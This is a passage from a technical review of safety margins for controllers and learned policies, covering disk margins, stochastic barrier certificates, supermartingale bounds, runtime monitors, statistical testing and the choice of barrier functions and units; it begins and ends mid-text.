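F = 2 + √(4 + q) and G = 2 + √(4 + s).

If the actual gain is k times the assumed one, stability requires 1 + (1 − k)FG > 0, so k must stay below 1 + 1/(FG). A gain error of 5.6% is enough to make the loop unstable when q = s = 1, and 0.01% is enough when q = s = 10,000. The margin can be arbitrarily small, even though each controller is optimal for its stated problem. The original system is unstable without control, but Doyle notes that similar examples exist for systems that are stable on their own.

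Reinforcement learning can inherit this weakness. If a policy receives only the sensor readings and the reward is the same weighted sum, successful training leads towards the same fragile controller. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) uses Doyle's example to show that reinforcement learning from partial observations can produce poor margins. As a remedy, it proposes adding random perturbations to the system's input during training. In two simple examples, this improved robustness but reduced performance somewhat. The paper leaves the theory behind the effect to future work.

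### Combined errors and disk margins

Gain and phase margins each assume that everything else is exact. The cart tolerates any increase in gain if there is no delay. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, well within its delay margin, a gain above 2.4 makes the loop unstable.

*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) gives an extreme example of a loop that tolerates gains from 0.2 to 2.1 and phase shifts of up to 45° separately, but becomes unstable under a small combination of the two. The paper explains that controllers designed by hand with graphical methods seldom had enough adjustable parameters to produce such a loop. Automated optimisation over a rich class of controllers can improve both separate margins while making the loop more sensitive to combined errors. Neural networks are among the richest classes engineers use, so the warning applies especially to policies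 trained for reward.

A disk margin covers both errors at once. It multiplies L by a complex number f, whose size is the gain error and whose angle is the phase error. In the symmetric version, which treats doubling and halving the gain as equally large errors, f can take any value

f = (1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2), with |δ| < α.

For α below 2, these values fill a disk around f = 1, and the disk margin is the largest α for which every f in it leaves the loop stable. With S = 1/(1 + L), the formula is

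α_max = 1 / max over ω of |S(jω) − ½|.

For the cart, S = s²/(s + 1)². The maximum of |S − 1/2| is 0.707, at ω = 1, so the disk margin is 1.41. This margin covers gains from 0.17 to 5.8 times nominal if the phase is exact, and phase errors of up to 70.5° if the gain is exact. These ranges are narrower than the separate gain and phase margins because the disk margin also covers simultaneous gain and phase errors. It covers phase errors of up to 65° at twice the nominal gain and up to 30° at five times the nominal gain.

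Seiler and colleagues analyze the loop 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10). The gain can rise by a factor of 3.6 or the phase can shift by 29° before the loop becomes unstable, if only one of them changes. The disk margin of 0.46 guarantees stability only for gains from 0.63 to 1.59 or phase shifts of up to 25.8°. These ranges are narrower because the disk margin also accounts for gain and phase changing together. Raising the gain by 23% while delaying the phase by 23° is enough to make the loop unstable.

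With several actuators, a test that perturbs one at a time can likewise miss an instability caused by small simultaneous errors in two of them, so Seiler and colleagues extend the disk margin to simultaneous errors in all channels. The margin needed also depends on frequency. In measurements on many hard disk drives, the design model was accurate at low frequencies but deviated in both gain and phase at higher ones, so a phase margin of 45° may be enough for a slow controller but too little for a faster one on the same drive.

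### Margins of neural and learned policies

A neural policy isn't linear, so the formulas above don't apply to it directly. Near a resting point, though, a smooth network behaves almost linearly, and engineers can calculate the margins of its linear approximation. *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations* (2018) derived linear stability margins and delay margins this way for networks that represent an optimal controller for a simulated quadcopter hovering in two dimensions. Among networks with more than one hidden layer, the stability margins showed no relation to the architecture, so a designer has to calculate them for each trained network.

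These margins apply only near the hovering point. For a flight between two points, the same work approximated how the path changes with the starting state and estimated how far from the planned start the approximation stays accurate. This analysis covers errors in the starting state but not in the motor or the timing.

Engineers can measure margins by experiment when they have no model. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes how to estimate gain and delay margins from closed-loop data. Such an estimate can guide training, but it is weaker than a proof because a finite run may end before a slow instability becomes visible.

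*Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) builds the proof into training. Each round has two steps:

1. Reinforcement learning changes the controller to increase its reward.
2. A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem, moves the controller into a set for which a Lyapunov argument certifies the required disk margin.

The proof replaces each neuron's activation function with inequalities that the function always satisfies, which makes the problem tractable. But the inequalities describe the function only loosely, so the proof may fail for a controller that does have the margin. The method then excludes that controller, which may lower the reward.

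A disk margin certified this way guarantees only stability. The cart's disk margin covers a gain of 0.3, but at that gain the cart hits the wall if it starts at 0.5 m and −1 m/s.

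## Stating the margin as a probability

The cart's certificate V ≤ 1 covers any push of up to 0.54 m/s², but random disturbances often have no largest value. Suppose small jolts from an uneven floor add up, over every 0.1 seconds, to a normally distributed change in velocity with a standard deviation of 4.5 cm/s. The average push over each interval then has a standard deviation of 0.45 m/s². About 23% of these pushes exceed the certificate's bound, so the certificate no longer guarantees anything, even though a cart near its target is extremely unlikely to hit the wall. The probability of a collision within a given time is a more useful margin for such a system.

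### Why unbounded noise rules out certainty

A normally distributed jolt can be arbitrarily large, although large ones are rare. From any state, some sequence of jolts pushes the cart into the wall, and if the run never ends, such a sequence will eventually occur. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) therefore recommends studying the probability of leaving the safe set within a limited time.

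According to a theorem published in 2021, a system stays safe with probability one if the expected rate of change of h is at least −h. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) disproves this with Brownian motion, a continuous random walk with no preferred direction. If the safe set is x ≥ 0 and h = x, the expected rate of change is zero, so the condition holds throughout the safe set. But a path that starts at x = 1 has a 32% chance of reaching zero within one second and a 92% chance within 100 seconds. The flawed proof follows the path from one crossing of a level to the next, but a Brownian path can cross a level infinitely often in an instant, so the argument may never get past that instant. Five other papers had used the theorem before it was disproved.

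A controller can keep the state safe with certainty if it pushes back hard enough near the boundary. Let μ be the expected rate of change of h, and σ the strength of the noise in h. So and colleagues show that h never reaches zero if μ/σ² grows at least as fast as 1/(2h) near the boundary. The value of 1/(2h) is 50 at h = 0.01 and 500 at h = 0.001. If μ/σ² grows only like 1/√h, the state can still reach the boundary. Both growth rates require a push with no upper limit, which a motor limited to 5 m/s² cannot supply.

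### A certificate for random motion

The stochastic version of a barrier certificate uses a function B that is high where the system is in danger, so 1 − B plays the role of h. It has three conditions:

- B ≥ 0 everywhere.
- B ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
- From every state with B < 1, the expected value of B after one step is no higher than its present value.

A sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its present value is called a supermartingale. Under these conditions, the probability of ever reaching the unsafe set is at most B at the starting state:

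1. Follow B along the run and freeze its value once it reaches 1. The frozen value still never rises in expectation, so its mean after T steps is at most B(start).
2. Let q be the probability that the run has reached the unsafe set by then. The frozen value is at least 1 in those runs and at least 0 in all others, so its mean is at least q.
3. Therefore q ≤ B(start). This holds for every T, so it also holds for a run that never ends.

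This result is called Ville's inequality. If B(start) = 0.05, for example, at most 5% of runs from that state ever become unsafe. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) reports that stochastic barrier certificates appeared alongside deterministic ones.

For the cart, no useful B meets all three conditions. The jolts never stop, so a collision is certain eventually, and B(start) would have to be at least 1. A weaker third condition lets the expected value of B rise by up to c per step. Its mean after T steps is then at most B(start) + cT, which gives

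P(unsafe within T steps) ≤ B(start) + cT.

Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2019) use this bound to design policies in *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates*. They note that allowing c > 0 makes a certificate easier to find. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) traces the method to work by Harold Kushner in 1967 and by Jacob Steinhardt and Russ Tedrake in 2012.

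The cart's Lyapunov function V can serve as B. It is never negative, and it is at least 1 at or beyond the wall. Without jolts it never rises while V < 1. The jolts add 0.002 to the mean of v² in each 0.1-second step, and V contains the term 0.5v², so the expected value of V rises by at most 0.001 per step. A cart at rest 8 cm from its target starts with V = 0.01. After 100 steps, or 10 seconds, the bound on its collision probability is

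0.01 + 100 · 0.001 = 0.11.

After 1,000 steps the bound is 1.01, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

### When the bound is far too high

The true probability of a collision within 1,000 steps is much smaller, below 10⁻⁴⁰. In the long run, the jolts move the cart around its target with a standard deviation of 7 cm, so the wall is 14 standard deviations away.

The bound is so loose because V is a poor choice of B. At a state with V = 0.1, it allows for a 10% chance of a crash before counting any future jolts. The true collision probability falls much faster than V as the cart gets closer to its target. An exponential function is a better match:

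B = e^(25(V − 1)).

This B is also at least 1 at the wall. It starts at 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹, and its expected value rises by at most 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ per step. The bound after 1,000 steps is now less than 4 in 10 billion, for the same cart, policy and noise. Such a function spans many orders of magnitude, so its logarithm can be easier to work with. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) applies logarithmic certificates to learned policies.

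A loose bound can also interfere with control. *Safe Control in the Presence of Stochastic Uncertainties* (2021) warns that supermartingale bounds may be too conservative to guide decisions in real time. If few actions are available, an overly strict condition may rule out all of them.

### Learned certificates for neural policies

In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021), Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues trained the first certificates of this family for neural policies. These certificates prove stability, not safety. Each is a nonnegative function V whose expected value falls by at least ε per step until the state reaches a target region. This guarantees that the system reaches the region with probability one, in at most V(start)/ε steps on average. With V(start) = 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 200 steps.

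To check the condition, a program has to bound the expected value of a neural network's output. Lechner and colleagues divide the possible noise values into cells, compute an upper bound on V in each cell, and average these bounds, weighted by the cells' probabilities. If three cells have probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 and upper bounds of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, the expected value is at most 0.725. Averaging samples of V would give only a statistical estimate. A grid with Lipschitz constants extends the check to all states, as in the deterministic case.

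They tested the method on a linear system with limited actions and on an inverted pendulum, each with two state variables. The policies had two layers of 128 neurons and were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Training and proving the certificates took 559 seconds for the linear system and 176 seconds for the pendulum.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) added a safety guarantee in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*. Their certificate proves that, with probability at least p, the system reaches a target without first entering the unsafe set. It requires V ≤ 1 at every starting state and V ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state. For p = 0.9, V must be at least 10 at unsafe states. V must also fall by at least ε per step in expectation until the state reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 −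 p). Multiplying V by 1 − p gives a function B that starts at no more than 1 − p and is at least 1 at unsafe states, so by Ville's inequality the probability of entering the unsafe set before the target is at most 1 − p. Abate explains that reaching the target follows from a separate convergence theorem.

The highest probabilities proved within a three-hour limit were 93.3% for a linear system, 92.1% for the pendulum and 90.4% for a task with two obstacles. For comparison, certificates trained for arrival alone, with the safety each one implied worked out afterwards, gave 83.4% for the linear system, 47.9% for the pendulum and no proof for the obstacle task.

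Certification also depends on how good the initial policy is. When Žikelić and colleagues cut PPO training from 100 iterations to 20, they could not certify any of the three policies without further training. Training the policy together with the certificate gave proven probabilities of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but the pendulum policy still could not be certified. In *Learning Stabilizing Policies in Stochastic Control Systems*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) likewise found that joint training easily gets stuck if the policy starts from random weights.

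Reinforcement learning may already produce a suitable certificate. Suppose a policy always reaches a target and stays there, earning 1 point per step at the target, with a discount factor of 0.9. The value function, which predicts the discounted sum of points, is 10 at the target, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away. Subtracting these values from 10 gives 0, 1 and 1.9, so the difference shrinks as the system approaches the target. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that this construction works for random systems and a broad class of temporal requirements. The policy must meet the requirement with probability one, and the expected time to reach the rewarded states must have an upper bound. The paper tests the construction on a grid world small enough to compute the value function exactly. If a network approximates the value function,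 the result is again only a candidate.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) deals with stochastic differential equations, in which noise acts continuously. Its training loss covers whole cells of states, so zero loss is a proof, as in the set-based training of Kranzlmüller and colleagues. All the results below guarantee that the system reaches the goal safely with a probability of at least 95%. Geometric Brownian motion, in which the noise grows with the state, can have any number of variables, so it is used to test how the method scales.

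| System | State variables | Trained networks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Certificate | 7 minutes |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Policy and certificate | 5 minutes |
| Lorenz system, chaotic without control | 3 | Policy and certificate | 3.9 hours |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | Policy and certificate | 23 hours |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | Certificate | 14 seconds |
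| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | Certificate | 11 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | Certificate | 71 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | Certificate | 32 hours |

An earlier tool verified the two-variable pendulum faster, in about two minutes, but ran out of memory on three-variable geometric Brownian motion. Every simulated run of the jointly trained policies succeeded, so the true probabilities are probably well above 95%.

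For ten variables, Kong and colleagues replace the cells with random samples. With 100,000 sampled states, training took 9.5 seconds and gave a bound of 99.994%. This bound applies only if the certificate's conditions hold for every state, but they may fail on up to 0.13% of states, weighted by the sampling distribution. That limit itself holds with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. The states where the conditions fail could include important ones, such as the hovering states that random sampling missed in the quadrotor test.

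### When the real noise differs from the model

All these proofs assume a particular noise model. If the floor becomes rougher, the cart's expected V may rise by more than 0.001 per step, in which case the bound no longer holds. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks for such changes while the system runs.

A single rise in the certificate doesn't show that the model is wrong, because random motion produces rises even when the model is correct. The monitor therefore accumulates evidence over many steps by placing bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it at each step by 1 + λs, where the stake λ is between 0 and 1 and the score s is positive if the certificate rose by more than its condition allows on average. As long as the condition holds, no betting strategy can increase the expected wealth,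 so the wealth is itself a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, its chance of ever reaching 100 is then at most 1%. A monitor that raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

One example is a robot that climbs a hill in small steps and slips back with probability 1/4. Its certificate is the distance to the target. A slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4. At the full stake, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.75 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.75, so the expected multiplier is 1. If the slip probability rises to 1/2, the wealth typically reaches 100 after about 34 steps. Changes that affect only part of the hill are harder to detect, so some of the betting strategies give more weight to recent observations or nearby states. Even if no alarm sounds, the certificate may be invalid at states the robot has not visited.

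### Average costs, clean tests and conformal bounds

As Žikelić and colleagues note, constrained reinforcement learning meets its cost limits only in expectation. Under a limit of 0.1, a policy can incur a cost of 0.1 in every episode, perhaps by slightly speeding, or a cost of 10 in one episode out of 100 and none in the others, perhaps by crashing once.

If costs are never negative, the limit on expected cost also restricts how often high-cost episodes can occur. An expected cost of 0.1 means that at most 1% of episodes can have a cost of 10 or more, by the same reasoning as step 2 of the certificate's proof. Discounting weakens this bound. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash with a cost of 10 after 100 steps counts as 3.7, so 2.7% of episodes could end in such a crash. A small training sample can also miss the crashes. If 1% of episodes end in one, a batch of 50 has a 61% chance of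 containing none.

A test without failures bounds the failure rate directly. If a policy fails in a fraction q of episodes, it passes 500 independent episodes with probability (1 − q)^500. That probability is about 5% when q = 0.6%, so 500 episodes without a failure rule out failure rates above 0.6% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.01% would take about 30,000 episodes without a failure.

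The calculation assumes that the test episodes resemble those in operation and that nobody chose the policy because it passed. If engineers test 20 policies on 500 episodes each, and each policy has a 0.6% chance of failing any given episode, the chance that at least one policy passes all 500 is 64%.

*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that samples alone cannot generally certify that an unknown system reaches its target with probability one, because a dangerous transition may be too rare to appear in the sample. Certification becomes possible if engineers know a lower limit on the probability of every possible transition. For example, if every possible transition from a state has a probability of at least 1%, the chance that 1,000 trials from that state all miss a particular transition is at most about 1 in 23,000.

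A conformal bound uses past runs to set a threshold for the next one. Suppose engineers record the cart's closest approach to the wall in each of 99 calibration runs and take the fifth-smallest distance as the threshold. If a new run takes place under the same conditions, its closest approach is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so the probability that it falls below the threshold is at most 5%. This method requires no model of the cart or the noise.

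The 5% is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. In about one set out of 20, more than 9% of new runs would fall below the threshold. The guarantee also stops applying if the floor, the starting positions or the policy changes. A new policy can reduce coverage sharply, as it did for the learned-model filter of Kushwaha and Biron.

Percentages from these methods can look alike but refer to different probabilities. Suppose a policy always crashes from one of 100 equally likely starting states and never from the others. Its average crash rate is 1%, so it meets an average limit of 1%. But a supermartingale certificate that covers every start could not guarantee any positive probability of safety, because the policy always crashes from one of them.

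| Statement | What the probability or average is taken over |
|---|---|
| Supermartingale certificate: at most 5% of runs become unsafe | The noise during a run, separately for each certified starting state |
| Expected cost of at most 0.1 | Starting states, noise and any random choices by the policy |
| Failure rate of at most 0.6%, at 95% confidence | 0.6%: future episodes; 95%: the selection of test episodes |
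| Conformal bound of 5% | The calibration runs and the new run together |
| Sampled certificate, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹ | The selection of sampled states |
| Monitor with at most a 1% chance of a false alarm | The noise during a run in which the certificate's condition holds |

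## Why the same safe set can give different margin values

Two certificate functions gave very different collision bounds for the cart on the uneven floor, although the policy and the noise were the same. Similarly, even without noise, two valid barrier functions can describe the same safe set and still give the same state very different values. The guarantee depends on the sign of the barrier function h, so the size of h need not mean anything.

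### Two formulas for one set

Take a system with one state variable, dx/dt = u with |u| ≤ 1, and the safe set x ≥ 0. Two possible barrier functions are

h₁ = x and h₂ = x/(1 + x²).

Both functions are zero at the boundary, positive inside the set and negative outside. Both are also valid. Inside the set, the action u = 0 satisfies the barrier condition by keeping both functions constant. Just outside, u = 1 satisfies it by making both rise fast enough.

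| State | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x = 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The state at 3 looks three times as safe as the state at 1 under h₁, but less safe under h₂. Both functions give the same guarantee, that a controller can keep x at or above zero forever from either state.

The choice of formula can still affect how the system moves. With α(h) = h, a safety filter based on h₁ lets the state at x = 0.5 approach the boundary at a speed of up to 0.5, while a filter based on h₂ allows up to 0.83.

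### Any value at any interior state

*On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) proves that if a safe set has a valid control barrier function h, we can pick any finite number of states inside the set, with any positive value and any gradient for each, and the set will have another valid control barrier function with exactly those values and gradients at those states. The new function is identical to h near the boundary.

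The proof multiplies h by a factor e^r, which is always positive and so never changes the sign:

1. Draw a small ball around each chosen state, so that the balls neither overlap nor touch the boundary. Outside the balls, set r = 0, which leaves h unchanged.
2. Let c be the value and w the gradient wanted at a chosen state z. Near z, set r(x) = log(c/h(z)) + (w/c − ∇h(z)/h(z)) · (x − z), and let r fade smoothly to zero towards the edge of the ball. The constant term produces the value c, and the linear term produces the gradient w.
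3. Inside the balls, the new function may fall faster than α allows. But its values there stay above some positive number, and its rate of change is bounded. Adding λh to α(h) for positive h, with a large enough λ, therefore permits the fall. Outside the balls, a larger α only loosens the condition.

The construction also works for the cart's safety value under full braking, W = p − v²/10. At 0.5 m and −1 m/s, W is 0.4. An equally valid function could have the value 0.01 at that state, with a gradient of 10 in position and 0 in velocity. It would fall by 10 per second whatever the motor did, so α(0.01) would have to be at least 10. The safe set and the guarantee that the cart can stay in it would be the same.

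Lin and colleagues consider safety scores computed from the state, the action, h and the gradient of h. They conclude that any such score that is the same for every valid h cannot depend on h or its gradient inside the set. This rules out h itself as a score, along with dh/dt and the slack dh/dt + α(h), even though the last two take the dynamics into account.

### Rewards built on h

The theorem matters for reinforcement learning because designers often add a safety bonus that grows with h. In the one-variable example, a policy whose only reward is this bonus moves away from the boundary forever if the bonus is h₁. If the bonus is h₂, the policy goes to x = 1, where h₂ is largest, so from x = 3 it moves towards the boundary.

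Multiplying h by 100 leaves the safe set unchanged but makes the bonus 100 times as large relative to the task reward. Kushwaha and Biron call the resulting trade-off between safety and performance brittle, because a poorly chosen weight can fail to prevent violations or make the policy too cautious.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) cites a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell that the optimal policy does not change when the added reward has the form γΦ(next) − Φ(now), where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. With Φ = h, the choice of formula for h would therefore not affect the optimal policy, but the added reward could not make that policy safer either.

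To change the optimal policy, Hao penalised closeness to obstacles directly. A simulated robot arm had to reach a goal near two pillars that its policy could not observe. The penalty began 8 cm from each pillar's surface and grew with the square of the distance the arm moved inside that limit. Policies trained with the penalty stayed at least 47.9 mm from the pillars, compared with 9.6 mm without it, and their paths were about 19% longer. When Hao then enlarged the pillars' radius from 3 to 5.5 cm, the policies trained with the penalty still reached the goal without a collision in more than 88% of episodes, while the success rate of the others fell below 10%. The penalty worked because Hao defined it in centimetres from a surface, which gave its size a physical meaning.

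*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) likewise fixes h as the signed distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. In 1,000 random test environments, a simulated point robot reached its goal 91.9% of the time after training with a barrier reward and 51.4% without one. The theorem is consistent with this result, but it means the result applies to this particular h. One part of the reward measures how far the proposed action falls short of the barrier condition, and would grow tenfold if h were ten times as large. The part that compares the proposed action with the filtered one would not change.

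### A bad set or a bad formula

A safety filter sometimes finds no permitted action that satisfies its condition. Lin and colleagues distinguish two causes. The infeasibility is "intrinsic" if, at some boundary state, every permitted action lets the state leave the set, in which case no choice of h or α can help. It is "representational" if a controller could keep the state in the set, but at some state inside it, no permitted action satisfies the condition defined by the chosen h and α.

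Their example of a bad formula, with its free constant set to 1, is

dx/dt = x(1 − x²) + xu, with |u| ≤ 1/4,

and the safe set −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. At both ends of the set the first term is zero, and u = −1/4 moves the state inwards, so the set is controlled invariant. Now take h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h/4. At x = 0.7, h is 0.51, and the condition allows it to fall at a rate of 0.13. Even under the best permitted action it falls at 0.25, so the filter has no solution.

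Doubling α to h/2 solves the problem at every state in the set. Changing h can also solve it. With α(h) = 3h/8, the condition still fails for h = 1 − x² but holds for h = 1 − x⁴. Lin and colleagues also show a run that stays in the set while the original filter has no solution, so a failed filter does not necessarily mean the state is in danger.

The cart with the set p ≥ 0 is an example of a bad set. Lin and colleagues simulated a vehicle with the same equations of motion between two walls, using a second-order condition with a gain of κ = 4. When the filter had no permitted actions left, they raised κ to 8. The filter then found permitted actions for a while, but the vehicle still hit the wall. It also hit the wall when it braked fully from the beginning.

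In states like the cart's at 2 m and −4.6 m/s, a higher gain makes the condition accept more actions, but none of them can prevent the collision. The set has to exclude such states, as the set W ≥ 0 does.

Engineers should therefore test the set before they adjust h or α. Kim similarly advises that when a hand-designed candidate fails, the intended set is often too large. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that finding the cause of a failure can be as hard as proving a barrier function valid.

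### How much actuator strength the boundary needs

The gradient of h at the boundary always points straight into the set, and only its length depends on the choice of h. Lin and colleagues use this direction to define a margin that is the same for every h. They call it the "invariance authority demand", which is the smallest fraction of the available actuator strength needed to stop the state from leaving the set.

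Let n be the inward direction at a boundary state, as a vector of length 1. If the dynamics are f(x) + g(x)u, then n · f is the speed at which the state moves inwards with zero input. The best permitted action adds the largest possible value of n · g u. If n · f is zero or positive, the demand is 0. Otherwise it is

demand = −(n · f) / (max over permitted u of n · g u),

or infinity if the input has no effect in that direction. The demand of the whole set is the largest demand anywhere on its boundary. The set is controlled invariant exactly when this number is at most 1. A demand of 0.5 means that half the actuator strength would be enough, and a demand of 2 means that the actuators would have to be twice as strong.

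Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a system that drifts outwards along two axes:

dx₁/dt = 0.4x₁ + u₁,  dx₂/dt = 1.4x₂ + 0.6u₂, with |u₁| ≤ 1 and |u₂| ≤ 1.

At the right edge of the disc of radius 1 around the origin, the state drifts outwards at 0.4 and the input can push back at 1, so the demand is 0.4. At the top edge, the drift is 1.4 and the input can push back at only 0.6, so the demand is 1.4/0.6 = 2.33. The demand of the disc is therefore 2.33, and no controller can keep every starting state inside it.

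Engineers can repair this by making the actuators 2.33 times as strong or by shrinking the set. An ellipse with the same width as the disc but a half-height of 0.43 instead of 1 has a demand of exactly 1. Shrinking the disc equally in every direction would also work, but it would give up space along the horizontal axis, where the actuator has more strength than it needs.

For the cart and the set p ≥ 0, the inward direction at the wall is the direction of increasing p. With zero input, the cart's velocity in this direction is v. The motor changes the velocity but has no immediate effect on the position, so the denominator is zero. The demand is therefore infinite for any cart at the wall and moving into it, even at 1 mm/s, and no motor is strong enough to make this set controlled invariant.

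A set that accounts for stopping distance has a finite demand. Suppose an approaching cart must have enough room to stop at a braking rate of b, so that p ≥ v²/(2b). The demand is then b/5 at every boundary state where the cart is moving towards the wall. For b = 5, which gives the set W ≥ 0, the demand is 1, so staying in the set takes the motor's full strength. For b = 2.5, the demand is 0.5, so the cart could stay in the set even if the motor lost half its strength.

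This margin describes the set as a whole and gives no value to individual states inside it, so it cannot show whether a cart at 5 m is safer than one at 0.5 m. It also assumes that the model is exact and that no outside force acts on the system.

### Margins with a fixed meaning

The theorem compares all valid functions for a set, so it matters much less once engineers agree on one of them. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) notes that any number with the right sign can express membership of a set, and then adopts the signed distance. Wherever this distance has a gradient, the gradient has length 1, so designers can't stretch or bend the function. In the one-variable example, the distance is x. Since the state moves at a speed of at most 1, it needs at least 3 seconds to reach the boundary from a distance of 3. The value h₂ = 0.3 at the same state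 can't be read as a minimum time in this way.

The distance to the boundary isn't always smooth. Between walls at 0 and 4 m, the distance to the nearer wall rises until 2 m and then falls, so it has no gradient there. *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation* (2026) uses a generalised gradient at such points. More importantly, as Lin and colleagues point out, distance to the boundary doesn't account for the dynamics or input limits.

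The safety value W accounts for both. *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes* (2024) explains that W is still a distance if the constraint margin ℓ is a signed distance.

This meaning comes from ℓ. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) proves that the sign of such a value identifies the safe states for any bounded, continuous cost with the right sign on failing and successful runs. Using p³ instead of p as the constraint margin would not change the cart's safe set, but it would lower W at 0.5 m and −1 m/s from 0.4 to 0.064.

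Even two margins with a clear physical meaning can give different values. For the cart, a second such margin is the spare speed √(10p) − |v|, which is how much faster the cart could approach and still stop.

| State | W | Spare speed |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 m, v = −1 m/s | 0.4 m | 1.24 m/s |
| p = 5 m, v = −6 m/s | 1.4 m | 1.07 m/s |

The cart at 5 m could stop with more room to spare, but an unexpected speed increase of 1.1 m/s would make a crash unavoidable for that cart and not for the other. Which margin is more useful depends on whether errors in position or in speed are more likely.

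W also doesn't measure how much the cart depends on its motor. A cart at rest 0.4 m from the wall and the one at 0.5 m and −1 m/s both have a W of 0.4 m. If the motor lost half its strength, W would stay the same for the cart at rest but fall to 0.3 m for the moving one. Lin and colleagues conclude that no single measure of the degree of safety is right for every purpose.

### When metres and degrees are mixed

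A fixed convention also needs fixed units. Suppose a walking robot must not touch a wall or tilt too far, and its margin is the smaller of the remaining distance in metres and the remaining tilt angle. Switching from degrees to radians can then change which of two states looks safer.

| State | Margin with degrees | Margin with radians |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0.5 m and 20° left | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| B: 0.4 m and 30° left | 0.4 | 0.4 |

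With tilt in degrees, the wall determines both margins, and A looks safer. In radians, A's remaining tilt is only 0.35, so B looks safer. Each margin's sign is the same in either unit, so the choice of unit would not affect a proof that the margin stays positive.

Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, suggest dividing each quantity in a mixed robustness score by its known operating range. In an example from *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, a robot's position must exceed 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and its battery level must exceed 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. Without this division, the combined score at position 6 is 1 whether the battery is at 31 or 100. After division, the position contributes 0.1 and a battery level of 31 contributes only 0.01, so the score reflects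 how close the battery is to its limit. But the score also depends on the choice of ranges. If the position scale ran from 0 to 100, the position would contribute 0.01 as well.

We can also combine lengths and angles by multiplying each angle in radians by a characteristic length L. For the walking robot, L could be the height of a sensor that must not move too far when the robot tilts. State B looks safer for any L below about 1.15 m, and A looks safer above that. The comparison is meaningful only if the chosen length has a physical justification.

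Cui, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Distance Fields for Heterogeneous Constraints in Robot Configuration Space*, measure the margin for every requirement on a robot arm in radians instead of the requirement's original units. For each requirement, such as avoiding collisions or keeping some motor torque in reserve, they find the joint positions that violate it. The margin is the distance from the current joint positions to the nearest violating ones. The margins are therefore directly comparable, and the smallest one is for the limit the arm would reach first. If the margin is 0.3 radians and the joints' combined speed is at most 1 radian per second, the arm can't violate any of the requirements for at least 0.3 seconds.

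This differs from the usual clearance in centimetres even when collisions are the only concern. How far the joints must turn to move the hand by 1 cm depends on the direction. In the arm's typical posture, they had to turn about 18 times as far in the hardest direction as in the easiest, and the ratio reached 50,000 near postures where the arm cannot move in some direction. A 1 cm clearance may therefore leave the joints a lot of room to turn or very little.

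Even with a common unit, engineers must decide how to weight the joints against each other and where to set the threshold for each requirement. With the thresholds in the study, 41% of joint positions violated the requirement that the hand can move easily in every direction, and 22% violated the stiffness requirement. Cui and colleagues note that a combined margin would mostly reflect the first requirement, and that designers should choose such a balance deliberately. The margin also depends only on joint positions, so an arm moving quickly towards a limit has the same margin as one at rest in the same posture.

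## When several dangers do not fit in one number

Cui and colleagues could compare their robot arm's margins because they measured them all in radians. But a common unit doesn't guarantee that one controller can keep several margins positive at once. A single number can also leave out a variable that grows without limit, or stay positive while the system stops short of its target.

### Two requirements, one action

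Suppose that one action u, with |u| ≤ 2, controls two quantities a and b, neither of which may become negative:

da/dt = −1 + u,  db/dt = −1 − u.

If u stays at 1, a stays constant, and if u stays at −1, b stays constant, so each quantity is a valid control barrier function for its own requirement. But u cancels in the sum a + b, which falls by 2 per second whatever the controller does. From a = b = 2, the sum reaches zero after two seconds, and after that at least one of the quantities is negative.

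A safety filter that enforces both barrier conditions with α(h) = h requires

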